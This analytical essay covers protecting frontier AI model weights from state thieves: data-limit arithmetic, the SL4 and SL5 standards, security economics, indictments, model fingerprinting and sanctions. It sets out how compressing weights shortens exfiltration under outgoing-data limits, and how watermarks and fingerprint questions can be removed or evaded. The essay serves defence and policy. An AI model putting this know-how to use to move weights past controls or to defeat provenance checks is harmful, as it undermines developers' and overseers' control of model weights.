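A thief can compress a model's weights before stealing them. Developers often run models at a quarter of their full size with little loss of ability, and RAND suggested assuming that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller, because a thief can spend time and money restoring the model afterwards. The table applies these figures to the 2-terabyte model, keeping the limit of 10 gigabytes a day and the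 1% daily chance of detection. The last column gives the daily limit that would bring the theft back to 200 days.

| Reduction in size | Data to steal | Days needed | Thief's chance of finishing | Limit needed for 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 TB | 200 | 13% | 10 GB a day |
| 4 times | 500 GB | 50 | 61% | 2.5 GB a day |
| 10 times | 200 GB | 20 | 82% | 1 GB a day |
| 16 times | 125 GB | 12.5 | 88% | 625 MB a day |
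| 100 times | 20 GB | 2 | 98% | 100 MB a day |

The evidence for the largest reductions in model size is thin. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, by about 16 times and restored it with further training. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed roughly ten times and given far less training afterwards, fell from 70.5% to 48.5%. The team based its case for going beyond 100 times on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, and did not test what the restored model could do. A state that wanted the most capable model might not accept losses as large as the second model's.

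Compression also takes computing power. The thief must either do it on the developer's own machines, which gives the developer another chance to notice, or move the full file out first. The team's calculations left this out.

Smaller models cause the same problem without any compression. If a developer could fit a dangerous ability into a 100-gigabyte model, a thief could steal the model in ten days, with a 90% chance of finishing. RAND warned that limits on outgoing data might stop being practical if this happened.

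Brown and colleagues also tested a way to trace stolen weights. They marked a copy of a model's weights with a hidden record of when and where the developer made it. If the stolen copy turned up, the developer could read the mark to learn which site had leaked it. The mark survived a small amount of further training, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

### What SL4 and SL5 add

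Thiergart, who co-leads the group drafting the SL5 standard, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers had just finished SL2 or were moving solidly into SL3, and that a few were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. This was a personal estimate, since developers don't publish their levels.

SL4 moves the most important defences from software to hardware. A developer might use cables that physically cannot carry more than the permitted amount of data. RAND suggested letting out no more than about 5% of the weights' size in a year. For the 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, so copying the full file would take 20 years, and a copy 100 times smaller would take 73 days. All changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least a day, so that an attacker who takes over several employees' computers cannot approve a change overnight. The security team needs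 about 100 people, including at least ten with direct experience of state hackers.

SL5 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network or in the sealed devices RAND described. Nobody may work on the system alone. RAND allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, or 600 gigabytes a year, which is six times the SL4 limit for a 2-terabyte model. The extra protection comes from requiring several people to review and approve each transfer. A thief who could fool the reviewers every time would get 200 gigabytes out in four months.

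In a draft dated March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues propose a stricter design, which puts the systems that use the weights in "weight enclaves", separate areas inside an isolated network. Each enclave stays within one building. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. They leave the exact limit to each developer, and suggest saving outgoing capacity by keeping a model's reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only what researchers need. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

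The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether even two encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link from a state. It also describes current methods as too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from hiding malicious content in the data a model learns from.

In July 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, also held a workshop on AI data centres, with sessions on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a security framework from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre (NIST, 2026). A few days later, NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which covers the threats to these data centres and the gaps in their security, and asked for comments by late September.

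The SL5 group wants developers to be able to reach the top level within six months of deciding to do so. Some preparation has to start much earlier, because secure buildings take years to plan and chip makers need years to add new security features.

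## What does the defence cost the developer?

A developer can compare the price of a security measure with what it costs an attacker or with the losses it prevents, and the two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a limit on outgoing data costs the developer $1 million and makes any theft $3 million more expensive. That adds three times as much to the attacker's costs as to the developer's, but if the theft would otherwise have cost $2 million, an OC4 operation with $10 million to spend can still afford it. Now suppose the limit costs the developer $10 million and the theft would otherwise have cost $8 million. The developer pays over three times what the limit adds to the attacker's costs, but the theft now costs $11 million, more than the operation can spend. If that removes a 5% chance of losing $1 billion, the developer has spent $10 million to avoid an expected loss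 of $50 million.

### The 37% rule

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the best-known model of how much a firm should spend on security. The model calculates the expected loss by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds, and the money the firm would then lose. Each extra dollar of security lowers the chance of success, but by less than the dollar before it. The firm should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss.

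Gordon and Loeb tried two broad families of formulas for how spending reduces the chance that an attack succeeds. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeded 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, and in most cases it was far lower. ActiveCyber (2026) still describes the model as a widely applied benchmark. For a developer with a 10% chance of losing $1 billion this year, the expected loss is $100 million, so the rule justifies spending at most about $37 million.

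A simple case shows where the figure comes from. Let D be the expected loss without extra security and z the amount spent, and suppose that every c dollars of spending divides the chance of theft by e (about 2.7). The firm wants to minimise its total cost:

**total cost = D·e^(−z/c) + z**

The best choice is z = c·ln(D/c) if D is larger than c. As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(x)/x, where x = D/c. The share reaches its maximum of 1/e when x = e.

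As security gets more expensive, the best amount to spend on it rises and then falls, because a small sum removes most of the risk when security is cheap and little of it is worth buying when it is expensive. With an expected loss of $100 million, the developer should spend $19 million if every $5 million spent halves the chance of theft, and $37 million if each halving takes $25 million. If each halving takes $50 million, the best amount falls to $24 million. If it takes more than about $69 million, the developer should spend nothing.

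In the model, a firm can also do best by spending nothing more on badly protected information. In one of the two families, spending works like adding layers, each as strong as the firm's existing defence. Suppose an attack is certain, success would cost the firm $100 million, and each layer costs $10 million. If the existing defence lets through 90% of attacks, a second layer lowers that to 81% and cuts the expected loss by only $9 million, so the firm shouldn't buy it. If the existing defence lets through 50%, a second layer cuts the expected loss by $25 million and a third by $12.5 million, so both are worth buying. The pessimists argue similarly that AI developers' weak defences may not be worth improving if improvements are expensive.

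### How the limit breaks

Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% was the limit for every formula that met their conditions. Kjell Hausken published the first counterexamples, but his formulas did not meet all of those conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* then gave a formula that met them all and for which the best level of spending was close to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition, about how smoothly the formula behaves, raised the figure to almost 100%.

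It can make sense for a firm to spend almost as much on protection as it expects to lose, because some risks disappear completely once it has spent enough. Suppose a firm expects to lose $100 million, and protection reduces that loss at a nearly steady rate until $90 million of spending removes it entirely. Each dollar then saves slightly more than a dollar almost to the end, so the firm should spend nearly all of the $90 million.

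Protecting model weights may fit even less well with Gordon and Loeb's assumption that the first dollars spent reduce risk the most. A half-built isolated network gives little protection, and closing nine of ten equally cheap routes still leaves the thief the tenth. A developer may have to spend a lot before the chance of theft falls at all.

The model also assumes that security spending doesn't affect whether anyone attacks. If stronger defences persuade some attackers not to try, the spending is worth more than the model estimates. Willemson noted that the model leaves out the attacker's higher costs, and said it was unclear how a defender's spending translates into costs for an attacker.

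Gordon and Loeb also assumed that the firm cares only about average losses, which is unrealistic for a firm that a single theft could ruin. They wrote that the model was "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or catastrophic losses. Model weights could be a national asset, and their theft could be a catastrophic loss.

### Harm to everyone else

A developer whose weights are stolen still has the model and can keep selling it. A state that uses the copy for hacking or weapons research harms other people, and one that uses it to improve its own models harms the developer's rivals as well. Brundage adds that the public may never hear of the theft, in which case the company may suffer no financial or reputational damage. If the developer would lose the $1 billion only after the theft became public, and there is a 50% chance that a theft becomes public, its expected loss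 falls to $50 million and its spending limit to $18 million.

If theft would cost everyone else ten times as much as it costs the developer, or $10 billion, the total loss is $11 billion. The expected loss is then $1.1 billion, and the 37% limit rises from $37 million to about $405 million. The table uses the simple formula above to compare what is best for the developer with what is best for everyone, including the developer.

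| Cost of halving the chance of theft | Best spending for the developer | Chance of theft left | Best spending for everyone | Chance of theft left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $19 million | 0.7% | $36 million | 0.07% |
| $10 million | $28 million | 1.4% | $63 million | 0.13% |
| $25 million | $37 million | 3.6% | $123 million | 0.33% |
| $50 million | $24 million | 7.2% | $197 million | 0.66% |
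| $70 million | Nothing | 10% | $241 million | 0.92% |

As security becomes more expensive, the developer's spending falls further short of what would be best for everyone. It spends about half of that amount in the first row and nothing in the last. Private incentives should therefore work fairly well for cheap measures, such as deleting stray copies, and badly for the measures that might stop a state. At $500,000 a person, the 100-person security team that SL4 requires would cost $50 million a year, more than any amount in the developer's column.

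The earlier advice to give up also changes. With $1.1 billion at stake instead of $100 million, a firm whose layers each let through 90% of attacks should buy 22 more layers for $220 million. That would cut the thief's chance of success from 90% to about 9%.

Competition further weakens the private incentive. A developer that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't will have less to spend on chips and researchers. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, called this a "tragedy of the commons". Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, thought companies' own incentives might get them to SL3, and a few to SL4, but not to SL5. One company's spending on security may also do little for the public, since a state that would be satisfied with any of three similar models can steal the least protected one.

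### Slower research

Spending on equipment and security staff is probably the smaller part of the burden on a developer. According to Brundage, the main burden is that security slows research and product releases. When fewer employees can reach the weights, some find it harder to contribute. When each team sees only part of the company's knowledge, fewer people look at any one problem, and solutions may take longer. Staff already complain about using company phones and two-factor login, and would probably object far more to leaving their electronics outside the office.

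Researchers who dislike the rules can also leave. Brundage imagines a measure that halves a company's speed, or annoys its researchers so much that they all join a nearby competitor or move abroad. No company could accept that when its lead over its closest competitor is at most a few months. The example is hypothetical, and Brundage thinks most measures are much less disruptive, but introducing all of them at once would be very disruptive, so companies add a few at a time.

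Even a small delay can cost more than the security measure that causes it. Suppose a measure costs $10 million to buy, halves the chance of theft, and slows research by 2%, or about seven days a year. If each day of delay costs the developer $5.5 million, the delay adds about $40 million, bringing the total cost to about $50 million. In the table, this moves the developer from the second row to the fourth, and the chance of theft it finds acceptable rises from 1.4% to 7.2%.

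In February 2024, Ladish guessed that top-level security would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but called this a rough estimate. Most of the relevant technology was even less developed then than it is now. Nobody outside the companies can check such figures, because developers don't publish measurements of how much security slows them down.

The cost could fall. Brundage argues that almost all uses of a model, even by the developer's own researchers, don't require direct access to its weights. If that is right, a developer can restrict access to the weights and slow down only a minority of its staff. Companies already do something similar with the private keys behind secure websites. Some of those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet billions of people use the web every day. The comparison is imperfect because a key is tiny and does one simple job, whereas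 researchers constantly modify their models and run new kinds of experiments on them.

Some security measures also save time. Single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many systems, is safer and more convenient than dozens of passwords. A serious theft would also slow research if it forced a developer to rebuild its systems.

### Do developers spend enough?

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, pointed to a mismatch between the risks the companies describe and what they spend on cybersecurity (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed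 Hackers*).

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had already conceded much of the point in its August risk report, which described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days as "out of scope" for its current protections. The report added that no frontier developer could stop them yet, and that Anthropic was investing heavily in being able to do so.

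Neuberger's criticism is plausible, because companies that describe catastrophic risks to the public are describing losses much larger than their own. The criticism is hard to test without knowing what the companies spend, but there are signs that spending has grown. By Ladish's account, Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, November 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic recruiting former intelligence staff, with OpenAI reportedly hiring from the CIA.

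In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the money is for AI tools, training and technical help for organisations that run essential services, starting in the United States. This spending may limit the damage that a stolen model could do, but it doesn't protect OpenAI's weights.

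### Sharing the bill

Developers can split the cost of research that all of them need. If six companies need the same sealed device for running models, and designing it costs $30 million, each pays $5 million by designing it together instead of $30 million by working alone. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has set aside more than $10 million for AI security research and evaluations in nearly three years. Divided equally, $10 million is only about $600,000 per company per year. The forum also runs a system for sharing information about threats.

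Shared research can greatly reduce the chance of theft because it makes security cheaper for everyone. If it cut the cost of halving that chance from $50 million to $10 million, the developer in the table would voluntarily spend only $4 million more, but its chance of theft would fall from 7.2% to 1.4%. That would still be ten times the level that is best for society as a whole.

Governments could pay for some of this work. Brundage suggests they fund research on confidential computing, give chip makers tax credits to bring it to production sooner, and promise to consider it when awarding contracts. Brundage also wants governments and philanthropists to support open-source designs for narrow interfaces to the weights. Smaller developers, which can't afford large security teams, would gain the most.

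Governments can also offer help that costs them little but that developers cannot buy. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. For example, an assessment of which suppliers a foreign intelligence service has already compromised could keep a developer from spending money in the wrong place.

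Subsidising each company's security directly would be much more expensive. In the third row of the table, the developer spends $37 million when $123 million would be best for everyone. Because the developer bears only one eleventh of the loss, the government would have to pay ten elevenths of the larger sum, or about $112 million, to make spending it worthwhile for the developer. Taxpayers may not want to cover nearly the whole security budget of some of the richest companies in the world.

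A legal requirement would make the developer pay the $123 million instead. It would also remove much of the competitive problem, at least among companies under the same law, because careful developers would no longer fall behind careless ones. That may be part of why a developer would ask for such a requirement. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, calls on governments to require AI developers to "secure the systems they control", along with the companies that host models and the organisations that build products on them. It also calls on governments to encourage more investment in cybersecurity.

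The value of such a law would depend on the security level it required. Requiring SL2 would change little, because the leading developers are probably past it. Meeting SL5 immediately would be impossible, and trying to do so could slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on as before. One compromise is to require the strictest protection only for the most capable models. Brundage similarly thinks that not every system should be locked down, and that developers should be able to trade convenience for security according to how sensitive a model is.

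A regulator would also need inside access to the companies. Anthropic could dismiss RAND's assessment because RAND had worked from outside, and a company that could dismiss an official inspection on the same grounds would have little reason to spend the extra $86 million.

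## Have attribution and indictments reduced state hacking?

Governments can raise the cost of a theft after it has happened by identifying the thieves, naming them and charging them. In Schechter and Smith's formula, this raises Pc, the chance of punishment, and F, its size. The United States has charged foreign state hackers since 2014. In the best-documented case, the number of Chinese break-ins that investigators detected began to fall soon after the first charges and was still falling when the United States threatened sanctions.

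### How investigators identify an attacker

*Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) describes attribution as two decisions. Government agencies first combine their intelligence and decide who was responsible, and officials then choose whether to tell the public.

Investigators rarely find a single decisive clue. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, explains how the company's analysts decide that a group is based in China. They look at how much money and staff an operation must have needed, whether its tools match those from earlier attacks, and whose data the group wants. They also look for mistakes, such as language settings left in the malicious code or working hours that fit one time zone. An attacker can fake such clues to frame another country, but faking all of them consistently for years is hard.

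The most advanced states find it easier to trace an attack to particular machines than to show which people or government are legally responsible, according to *Bumpy road to a meaningful international law of cyber attribution*. Spy agencies may be able to show who is responsible by intercepting messages or breaking into the hackers' own computers. US agencies rate their confidence in their judgements as low, moderate or high, depending on the quality of the evidence.

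Prosecutors need more evidence to charge someone than an intelligence agency needs to attribute an attack. They have to name individuals, convince a grand jury or judge that there is probable cause, and be ready to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt in open court. An agency may therefore be highly confident about who carried out an attack even when prosecutors cannot bring a case because the evidence is secret or inadmissible.

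Companies also attribute attacks, but they are not neutral. Hinck and Maurer note that a company can avoid hard questions about its security by blaming a foreign state. If a criminal gang stole an AI developer's weights, the developer would have the same incentive to blame a state. This is one reason to have several independent investigators, as Eichensehr (2020) recommends, instead of a single international body.

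### What publishing the evidence gives away

A government that publishes evidence of hacking risks losing its sources, much as an attacker risks losing an exploit by using it. US indictments have included hackers' photographs, internet searches and chat messages to their superiors, and hackers can learn from the published messages which accounts to abandon.

Publicly exposing attackers' tools also has mixed effects. FireEye followed one group that had used the same set of tools since 2009. After a report exposed one of the most important in late 2014, the group spent time and money developing replacements, some of them harder to detect, and defenders lost a reliable way to recognise the group. But it also kept using some of the exposed tools, so defenders who had read the report could still catch it.

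A government can also damage its credibility by overstating its case. On August 26, 2026, the US Justice Department announced that the victims of a Chinese group called QTFY included the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA. Two days later it changed "victims" to "targets", because its own affidavit described fewer successful break-ins (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*). The affidavit still described confirmed intrusions, including some at national laboratories.

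### The 2014 charges and the 2015 agreement

In February 2013, Mandiant published evidence that a unit of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had spent years stealing companies' secrets. The Chinese government denied it. In May 2014, the Justice Department charged five PLA officers with stealing from companies including Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and Alcoa. These were the first US charges against a foreign state's personnel for commercial hacking.

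The US increased its pressure on China in 2015. In April, President Obama signed an order that allowed the government to freeze the property of people involved in serious hacking, and by September the press was reporting that the government was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. On September 25, during a visit by President Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed not to carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

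FireEye tested whether the agreement had worked by reviewing the activity of 72 groups it believed were based in China or supported Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. About 60 to 70 groups were active in 2013, compared with 13 between September 2015 and June 2016.

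The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. FireEye did see a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that China may have wanted to avoid embarrassment.

Exposure alone had not been enough to reduce the hacking, since FireEye still counted more than 70 active break-ins 14 months after Mandiant's report on the PLA. Break-ins began to decline soon after the indictment, but this is a single case, and other things were changing in China at the same time.

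### Other explanations for the fall

Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption. Some hackers had been using government resources to steal for their own profit, and a crackdown would have reduced break-ins whatever the United States did. FireEye thought both the reforms and American pressure mattered. One of its managers told FCW that merging the army's hacking units might have caused an "administrative lull".

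The timing leaves it unclear whether the indictment caused the decline. Xi began the anti-corruption campaign before the indictment, but the largest reorganisation, which put the army's hacking units under a new Strategic Support Force, came on December 31, 2015, after break-ins had already been falling for a year and a half. FireEye reported a combined decline across the United States and the 25 other countries. If the decline was as steep abroad, a cause inside China becomes more likely, because Hinck and Maurer found no US ally that had brought similar charges. Separate monthly counts for each country would have been a better test, but FireEye did not publish them.

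The hackers may also have become better at hiding, and FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected. Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, think better hiding and Xi's crackdown were the more likely causes of the apparent slowdown. The blog emptywheel noted that companies often call investigators months or years after a break-in. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, spies went undetected for a median of 122 days. With the same median, a count made in June 2016 would have missed more than half of the break-ins that started that spring. Late discovery is a weaker explanation for the fall in 2014, since investigators had two more years to find those break-ins.

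FireEye's reports about its own business suggest that the decline in Chinese hacking was real. The company said its investigations had become shorter and smaller, and in 2016 it cut jobs and lowered its revenue forecast for the year from $780–810 million to $716–728 million (International Business Times UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*). FireEye had no commercial reason to invent a decline, since it sold protection against Chinese hackers. But it would also have had less work if the hackers had become better at hiding.

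The fall did not last. Goldsmith and Williams point out that some of the thefts in the 2017 and 2018 indictments took place after Xi's promise, and that by late 2018 US officials were saying Chinese commercial hacking was back at full strength. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. American pressure probably contributed to a drop, lasting two or three years, in the kind of theft that FireEye could detect.

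The agreement would also do little to protect an AI developer, because it covers only theft meant to help companies compete. A state that stole model weights for its hackers or weapons laboratories could claim it had complied. Goldsmith and Williams doubt that the two countries ever agreed on what the wording meant.

### Later charges and arrests

US prosecutors have continued to bring charges, increasingly against people who work for private contractors.

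| Charges announced | Defendants | Alleged connection to the state |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | Officers of the Chinese army |
| 2017 | 3 | Employees of a Chinese cybersecurity company |
| 2018, APT10 group | 2 | Worked with China's Ministry of State Security |
| 2020, Equifax breach | 4 | Members of the Chinese army |
| 2024, APT31 group | 7 | Worked for a front company of the Ministry of State Security |
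| 2025, i-Soon and APT27 | 12 | Contractors, and two officials of the Ministry of Public Security |
| 2025, Hafnium campaign | 2 | Contractors for the Ministry of State Security |
| 2018, expanded in 2026, Mabna Institute | 17 | Iranian company working for the Revolutionary Guard |

Few of the defendants have appeared in court. Hinck and Maurer counted 24 cases against 93 foreigners between 2014 and their 2020 article, including some over online influence campaigns. Police had arrested only about six of the 93 (6%).

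Police made two more recent arrests while the accused hackers were on holiday abroad. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan in July 2025, and Italy extradited him to the United States in April 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of taking part in Hafnium, the campaign that exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange. His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, is still free, and the State Department is offering $10 million for information about where he is (Greig, 2026, *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese 'Hafnium' hacker*). Police arrested Amir Barati of the Mabna Institute in Montenegro in June 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Iranian accused of hacking American universities extradited from Montenegro*). Prosecutors say his group stole at least 31 terabytes of academic data, more than 15 times the size of a 2-terabyte model.

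### The risk for officers and for contractors

A hacker goes to prison only if somebody discovers the theft, investigators identify the hacker, prosecutors bring charges and police make an arrest. Suppose each of the first three steps happens half the time, and police arrest 6% of those charged. The hacker's chance of going to prison, Pc, is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.06, or 0.75%. If the hacker considers prison as bad as losing $5 million, the expected cost is $37,500.

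An OC4 operation employs 100 people and has a budget of $10 million. If prosecutors could name all of them and each wanted compensation for the risk, the state would have to pay $3.75 million, more than a third of the budget. But prosecutors usually name only a few, and compensating ten defendants would cost $375,000, less than 4% of the budget.

The risk also varies widely between hackers. An army officer who never leaves China faces almost none, and even a captured officer may escape punishment. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers during an operation and sent them home, because the government did not treat the case as a criminal inquiry. A contractor who wants to holiday in Europe, sell services abroad or send children to a foreign university has much more to lose. So do recruiters such as Xu Yanjun, whose work required him to meet people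 outside China.

A state can respond to indictments by using officers for its most sensitive operations and telling its contractors not to travel abroad. The travel restriction makes hiring harder, since good engineers can work for other employers. The effect on a top-priority theft would still be small, because even a $3.75 million cost is under 0.4% of the budget of a $1 billion OC5 operation.

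Punishment also comes late. Xu Zewei was arrested four years after the last of the alleged Hafnium break-ins, and Barati about 13 years after the Mabna Institute began its attacks. By contrast, open models took about three months to match one of Anthropic's best models. A thief could get most of a stolen model's value long before being charged.

### Are the charges worth bringing?

Based on the public record, Goldsmith and Williams judged the indictment policy "a magnificent failure". They saw no reason for China's leaders to change course, because the billions of dollars that China gains from theft far outweigh the indicted hackers' loss of freedom to travel. They also thought that charges could make matters worse, because a government that announces large losses and then arrests almost nobody shows other countries that they can steal from it safely.

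The last point is the hardest for supporters of the policy to answer, but it assumes that other countries would not otherwise know about the losses, and many breaches become public anyway. Justice Department officials have argued the opposite, that failing to charge state hackers would signal that they could act with impunity.

Supporters also see indictments as useful even when a government keeps spying. Hinck and Maurer agree that the charges do not seem to hurt adversaries enough to make them stop, but see value in "persistent enforcement", their term for repeatedly disrupting hackers' work. Charges let the authorities seize web domains and accounts. They can also make contractors less willing to work for a state, or the state less willing to use contractors whose names are public. After several governments named Russian intelligence officers in 2018, the investigative group Bellingcat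 used the names to find a vehicle register listing 305 people who probably worked for the same agency.

In Schechter and Smith's formula, this kind of benefit would raise Pd, the chance of losing an exploit, rather than the punishment. In the earlier example, doubling the punishment reduced the exploit's value by only 2%, while doubling Pd halved it. Publishing details of an attacker's tools may therefore reduce an exploit's value more than the prison sentence prosecutors seek.

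The QTFY case was mainly meant to disrupt the group. The FBI seized the domains behind two of its systems, one of which scanned for vulnerable computers, and, with the NSA, published technical details so that other organisations could look for signs of the group (The Washington Times, 2026). The domains were written into the software, so seizing them disabled it. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, supports such operations but expects China to rebuild because the systems are so useful. If it does, the benefit is the time and money it has to spend on rebuilding.

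Charges may also help to establish rules between states. Finnemore and Hollis's *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020) acknowledges that accused states deny the accusations and keep hacking, and that accusers seldom mention international law. But Finnemore and Hollis see a broader role for accusations than shaming. As Hinck and Maurer describe the argument, repeated accusations could gradually shape what states accept as lawful. Nobody can yet measure this effect, and it would be too slow to protect a model from theft next year.

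Other countries can also copy the tactic. China could charge American military hackers, and Russia has already sanctioned Justice Department officials over the arrest of a Russian hacker. Hinck and Maurer thought that American hackers were less likely than their adversaries to be extradited from a third country, which makes this exchange somewhat favourable to the United States.

### Proving that a model is stolen

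The theft of an AI model is harder to attribute because the original still works, so the developer may not know someone has copied it. If the developer missed the intrusion, its best chance of discovering the theft is to find the stolen model in use.

Model fingerprinting is a way to check whether one model came from another. A developer can train its model to give particular answers to secret questions, then put those questions to a suspicious model. Suppose there are ten questions, and an unrelated model would give the right answer to each one time in a thousand. The chance that it gets at least three right is about 1 in 8 million, so three matches would be strong evidence that the suspicious model is a copy, provided the questions had stayed secret.

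The test's secret questions often survive ordinary retraining, but researchers who set out to remove or evade them have often succeeded. Using the questions as evidence may also mean revealing them, after which anyone with another stolen copy could remove them. The hidden marks that Brown and colleagues put into a model's weights could show which site had leaked a copy, but reading them requires the suspect's weights, which a rival that sells access to its model over the internet does not have to hand over.

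Developers can also compare models without planting anything. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that one of Huawei's Pangu models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, citing similar statistical patterns in their weights. Huawei denied the claim. The comparison was possible only because both companies had published their weights.

If a developer can see only the answers of a rival's model, the rival can plausibly attribute similarities to distillation, which is a different accusation from breaking into the developer's network. A model trained on millions of Claude's answers may sound like Claude and make some of the same mistakes, even if nobody took Claude's weights. Records of an intrusion would help to settle the question, but many companies keep them for only about 90 days.

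Fingerprinting cannot help if the thief keeps the model private. A spy agency that uses stolen weights for hacking or to analyse intercepted messages never has to let outsiders query the model. The American government might still learn of the theft from its own spies, but it might not want to expose those spies in court.

A successful test would show only where the model came from. Prosecutors would still have to connect particular people to the theft and, for economic espionage, connect the theft to a foreign government. Much of the case against Linwei Ding failed on the connection to a foreign government. Sanctions require neither a jury nor an arrest, so a government could use them against a company it was confident had used a stolen model.

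## Can sanctions take the profit out of stolen AI technology?

Unlike an indictment, which threatens the people who carried out a theft, sanctions and trade restrictions threaten whoever profits from it. A company that buys stolen weights may have hacked no one, and its managers may never face an American court, but it probably needs foreign customers, banks and chips. Losing these lowers L, the value of the theft to the thief in Schechter and Smith's formula. Halving L in the earlier example, from $10 million to $5 million, cuts the value of the exploit from $19.6 million to $9.6 million, a far larger drop than doubling the punishment produced.

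### What each measure cuts off

| Measure | Who imposes it | What the target loses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking sanctions | Treasury | Property in the United States and business with Americans | A target may have neither |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | American chips, software and other technology, unless the seller gets a licence | The target can still sell its own products |
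| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | The president, through the State Department and Treasury | A choice of penalties, which can include both of the above | The president must first decide that the theft qualifies |
| Import ban | International Trade Commission | American sales of goods made with stolen trade secrets | Services delivered online |

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, fits the theft of AI technology best. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the act covers foreigners who knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft could seriously threaten national security or the economy. It also covers people who finance such a theft and companies that the thieves control. The president must impose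 at least five of 12 penalties on each company the act covers.

To sanction a company, the government must decide that it acted knowingly, which a company that bought stolen weights through a middleman could deny. The government does not have to show that a foreign state was behind the theft, though it had to in Linwei Ding's espionage case.

Import bans work better for goods than for AI models. In 2015 a US appeals court ruled that the International Trade Commission's power covers physical articles, not data sent electronically. The commission might therefore be able to block imports of a robot that contains a stolen model, but not a foreign website selling access to the same model. The 2023 Act has the opposite gap, since its blocking penalty exempts imported goods.

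### Operation Zero

The government first used the Act in February 2026 against Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought eight exploits from Peter Williams. The US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) announces sanctions on the broker, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and Special Technology Services, a company Zelenyuk had set up in the United Arab Emirates. Because Williams began stealing in 2022, before the Act took effect, the department relied on his later thefts.

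The Treasury sanctioned the same three on the same day, along with four others, under President Obama's 2015 order on hacking. According to SecurityWeek, the four were Zelenyuk's assistant, a suspected member of the Trickbot hacking group, a former associate named Azizjon Mamashoyev, and the exploit brokerage Mamashoyev founded in the Emirates and Uzbekistan.

OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, lists five penalties on each of Zelenyuk's companies. The government froze their property and barred them from large American loans, American investment, and any currency trade or bank transfer under US jurisdiction. Foreigners who deal with the companies also risk sanctions, according to the notice.

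Nobody has published evidence that Operation Zero's trade has shrunk. The broker cut its top offer six months before the sanctions, so the sanctions cannot explain it. There are also reasons to expect a small effect. The broker paid Williams in cryptocurrency, which needs no bank, and its customers include the Russian government. The State Department thought Zelenyuk created the Emirati company partly to get around earlier sanctions on Russian bank accounts. The new sanctions cover that company, but he could register another.

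The sanctions came too late to contain the stolen tools. Dallas Express' *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Russian Broker For Theft Of Government Cyber Tools* (2026) reports that Operation Zero had already resold them to at least one unauthorised buyer.

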